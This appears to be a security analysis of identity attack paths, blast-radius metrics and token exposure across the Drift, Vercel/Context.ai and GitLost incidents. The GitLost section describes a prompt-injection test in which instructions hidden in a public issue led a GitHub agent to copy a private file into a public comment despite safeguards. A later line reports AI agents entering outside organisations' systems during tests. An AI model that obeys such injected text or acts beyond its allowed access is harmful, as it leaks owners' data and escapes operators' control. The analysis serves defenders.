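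A graph of Vercel's own accounts could have shown that the employee's account led to customers' secrets. But unless the graph included the consent, Context.ai would not have appeared in it, and the graph could not have reported a blast radius for Context.ai's token. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that limiting permissions is not enough, because a company also needs to know which tools its employees have connected and where those connections lead.

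Suppose E7 in the example company connects an outside application to their work account, and the application's operator can take over that account. The operator can then reach E7, the operations administrator, the identity administrator and the backups, for a weighted sum of 25. If E8 had connected the application instead, the operator would reach only E8's account. If the application counts as a principal, exposure would be 11 of 12 in the first case and 10 of 12 in the second.

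The company could also add the edge to the graph before anyone gives consent, as with the right to create the "ESX Admins" group. If every employee may approve any application, an analyst can add one node for an unknown outside application, with an edge to each of the eight employees. That node reaches all 17 others. This result is too coarse for ranking applications, but it's a good reason to restrict who can approve them. Context.ai writes that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access.

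### An agent that leaked a private file

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let an AI agent respond to events in a code repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test at Noma Security in which the agent read new issues (public messages about a project), replied in comments and had read access to the organisation's other repositories. The researchers hid instructions in an issue, and the agent followed them, fetching a file from a private repository and posting its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got around them.

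The attacker in this case never holds the credential. The agent has direct access to private repositories, so an ordinary list of its permissions would have revealed the danger without a search for paths. The blast radius would have been every repository the agent could read, although the researchers took only one file.

The exposure measurement would have been much less accurate without an "anonymous" node in the graph for the strangers who could open an issue. The graph would also need to show how data could leave the private repository. Reading a private file and posting a public comment are each harmless in many workflows, but together they let information flow from the private repository to everyone. A blast radius counts the repository and the comment page as two reachable resources, but it doesn't record that the agent can copy data from the repository to the page.

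The organisation could break this path by removing either permission. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes settings that restrict which repositories an agent can access and whose content it sees. These settings can only narrow the access that the workflow's tokens already give. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the product became generally available on October 28, 2026, so many more organisations can now make this choice.

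OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, which is further evidence that an agent can reach more than its operators intended.

### Harm without tier zero

The table gives the readings that each organisation would probably have seen beforehand, judging by the published accounts.

| | Drift at Cloudflare | Vercel | GitLost test |
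|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credential | Drift's token for Salesforce | Context.ai's token for an employee's Google account | The workflow's own token |
| Edges from the credential to the data | 1 | At least 4 | 1 |
| Blast radius beforehand | Salesforce | None reported, because the token was missing | Every repository the workflow could read |
| Reported path to tier zero | None | None | None |
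| Edges probably missing | Drift's systems to the token, and support cases to customers' accounts | Context.ai to the employee, and variables to customers' systems | Strangers to the agent, and private files to the public |

If Drift's credential had no path to Cloudflare's tier zero, it would have added nothing to the exposure count, and its edge into Salesforce would not have appeared on a list of tier-zero choke points. A team could have removed every path to its identity administrators and still had its support cases stolen. A privilege zone around customer records would have included the edge, if the company had defined one.

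Drift's token store was a choke point for Salesloft, with paths to hundreds of customers. No customer could have seen this in its own graph, which would have shown Drift as just another application with access to Salesforce.

The stolen data also led to other companies. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel breach a double supply-chain attack, because the attacker used Context.ai to get to Vercel and Vercel to get to its customers. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker in the Drift case mainly wanted credentials and searched the stolen data for them. A company that weights its customer records only by privacy would therefore set the weight too low.

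Tier zero still matters, because its compromise could have done much more damage. If the Vercel attacker had altered the company's software packages, the harm could have spread to anyone who installed them. The published accounts don't establish whether the attacker had no path to the packages, ran out of time or had other priorities.

### Time and volume

GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding exposed credentials, argues that tricking an agent only starts an incident and the agent's reach determines how much damage follows. The contrast between Cloudflare and Sophos supports this. But as far as Cloudflare's account shows, the attacker had the same reach on August 12 as on August 17, and the difference in harm came from what happened in between.

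A simple formula for the amount copied by time t is

min(V, rt)

where V is the amount within reach, r is the copying speed and t is the time since copying began. The blast radius gives an idea of V but contains neither r nor t. At Cloudflare, the attacker spent about four and a half days inside Salesforce before starting the main copy. Revoking the token within four days of the first login would have prevented that copy, although the attacker had taken some case data on August 13 and might have hurried if the token had been about to expire.

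The main copy took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so only a very fast response could have stopped it once it began. Limiting the copying to a hundredth of that speed would have stretched it to 5.6 hours. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after that. The copy would have had to run more than a thousand times slower to be unfinished when Salesloft acted.

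Speed limits may still be worthwhile for an agent that answers one customer at a time and doesn't need to export the whole database. An agent that can read only one record per conversation can have the same blast radius, one database, as an agent that can copy everything in minutes. A company could record the number of readable records, the maximum export speed and the token's lifetime beside the blast radius. It could also run a drill to measure how long it takes to notice misuse and revoke the token.

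Context.ai's experience shows why that last figure matters. The company closed the affected cloud environment after the March break-in, but learned of the token theft only on April 19, from information Vercel provided. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens that someone has already copied from it. Vercel warns its customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project, because the old ones may still work elsewhere.

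Stolen credentials can remain useful for years. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the exposed secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. But a short-lived token would have made little difference in the GitLost test, because the agent gets a working credential whenever it runs and an attacker only has to start another run.

### Drawing the graph afterwards

Case reports are a biased sample because they leave out companies that had the same kind of path but no intruder. An automatically generated note in the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, classifies the breach as an incident because the harm had already happened. The cases can therefore show that a path is usable, but not how often attackers use one.

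GitLost has a different bias, because the researchers chose the workflow's permissions and owned the repositories. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed attack of this kind outside the test as of September 2026. The test shows that such a configuration was dangerous, but not how many organisations used one.

Investigators also revise their accounts of the paths attackers took. The security company Trend Micro first reported that the Vercel intrusion began around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the product involved. It later moved the start to about February 2026. In the Drift case, Larsen and colleagues first relayed Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce integration were unaffected. Two days later, they warned that the theft had affected other integrations.

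Even a correct reconstruction gives the metrics an unfair advantage. An analyst who already knows the route will include every edge on it, so the graph always contains the path. SpecterOps writes that no identity team had mapped the connection from Context.ai to Vercel, but it relied on public reports and published this two days after Vercel disclosed the breach. Vercel doesn't say in its bulletin whether it had such a graph or what the graph contained.

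Picking out the compromised credential from all the others is a harder test of the metric. If 40 applications could read a company's Salesforce records, each would have had at least that blast radius, and the score alone might have given no reason to suspect Drift. After the attack, Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce and reconnected them under stricter controls. A company that saves dated scores for all its applications can later check how the one involved in an incident ranked, without redrawing the graph from memory.
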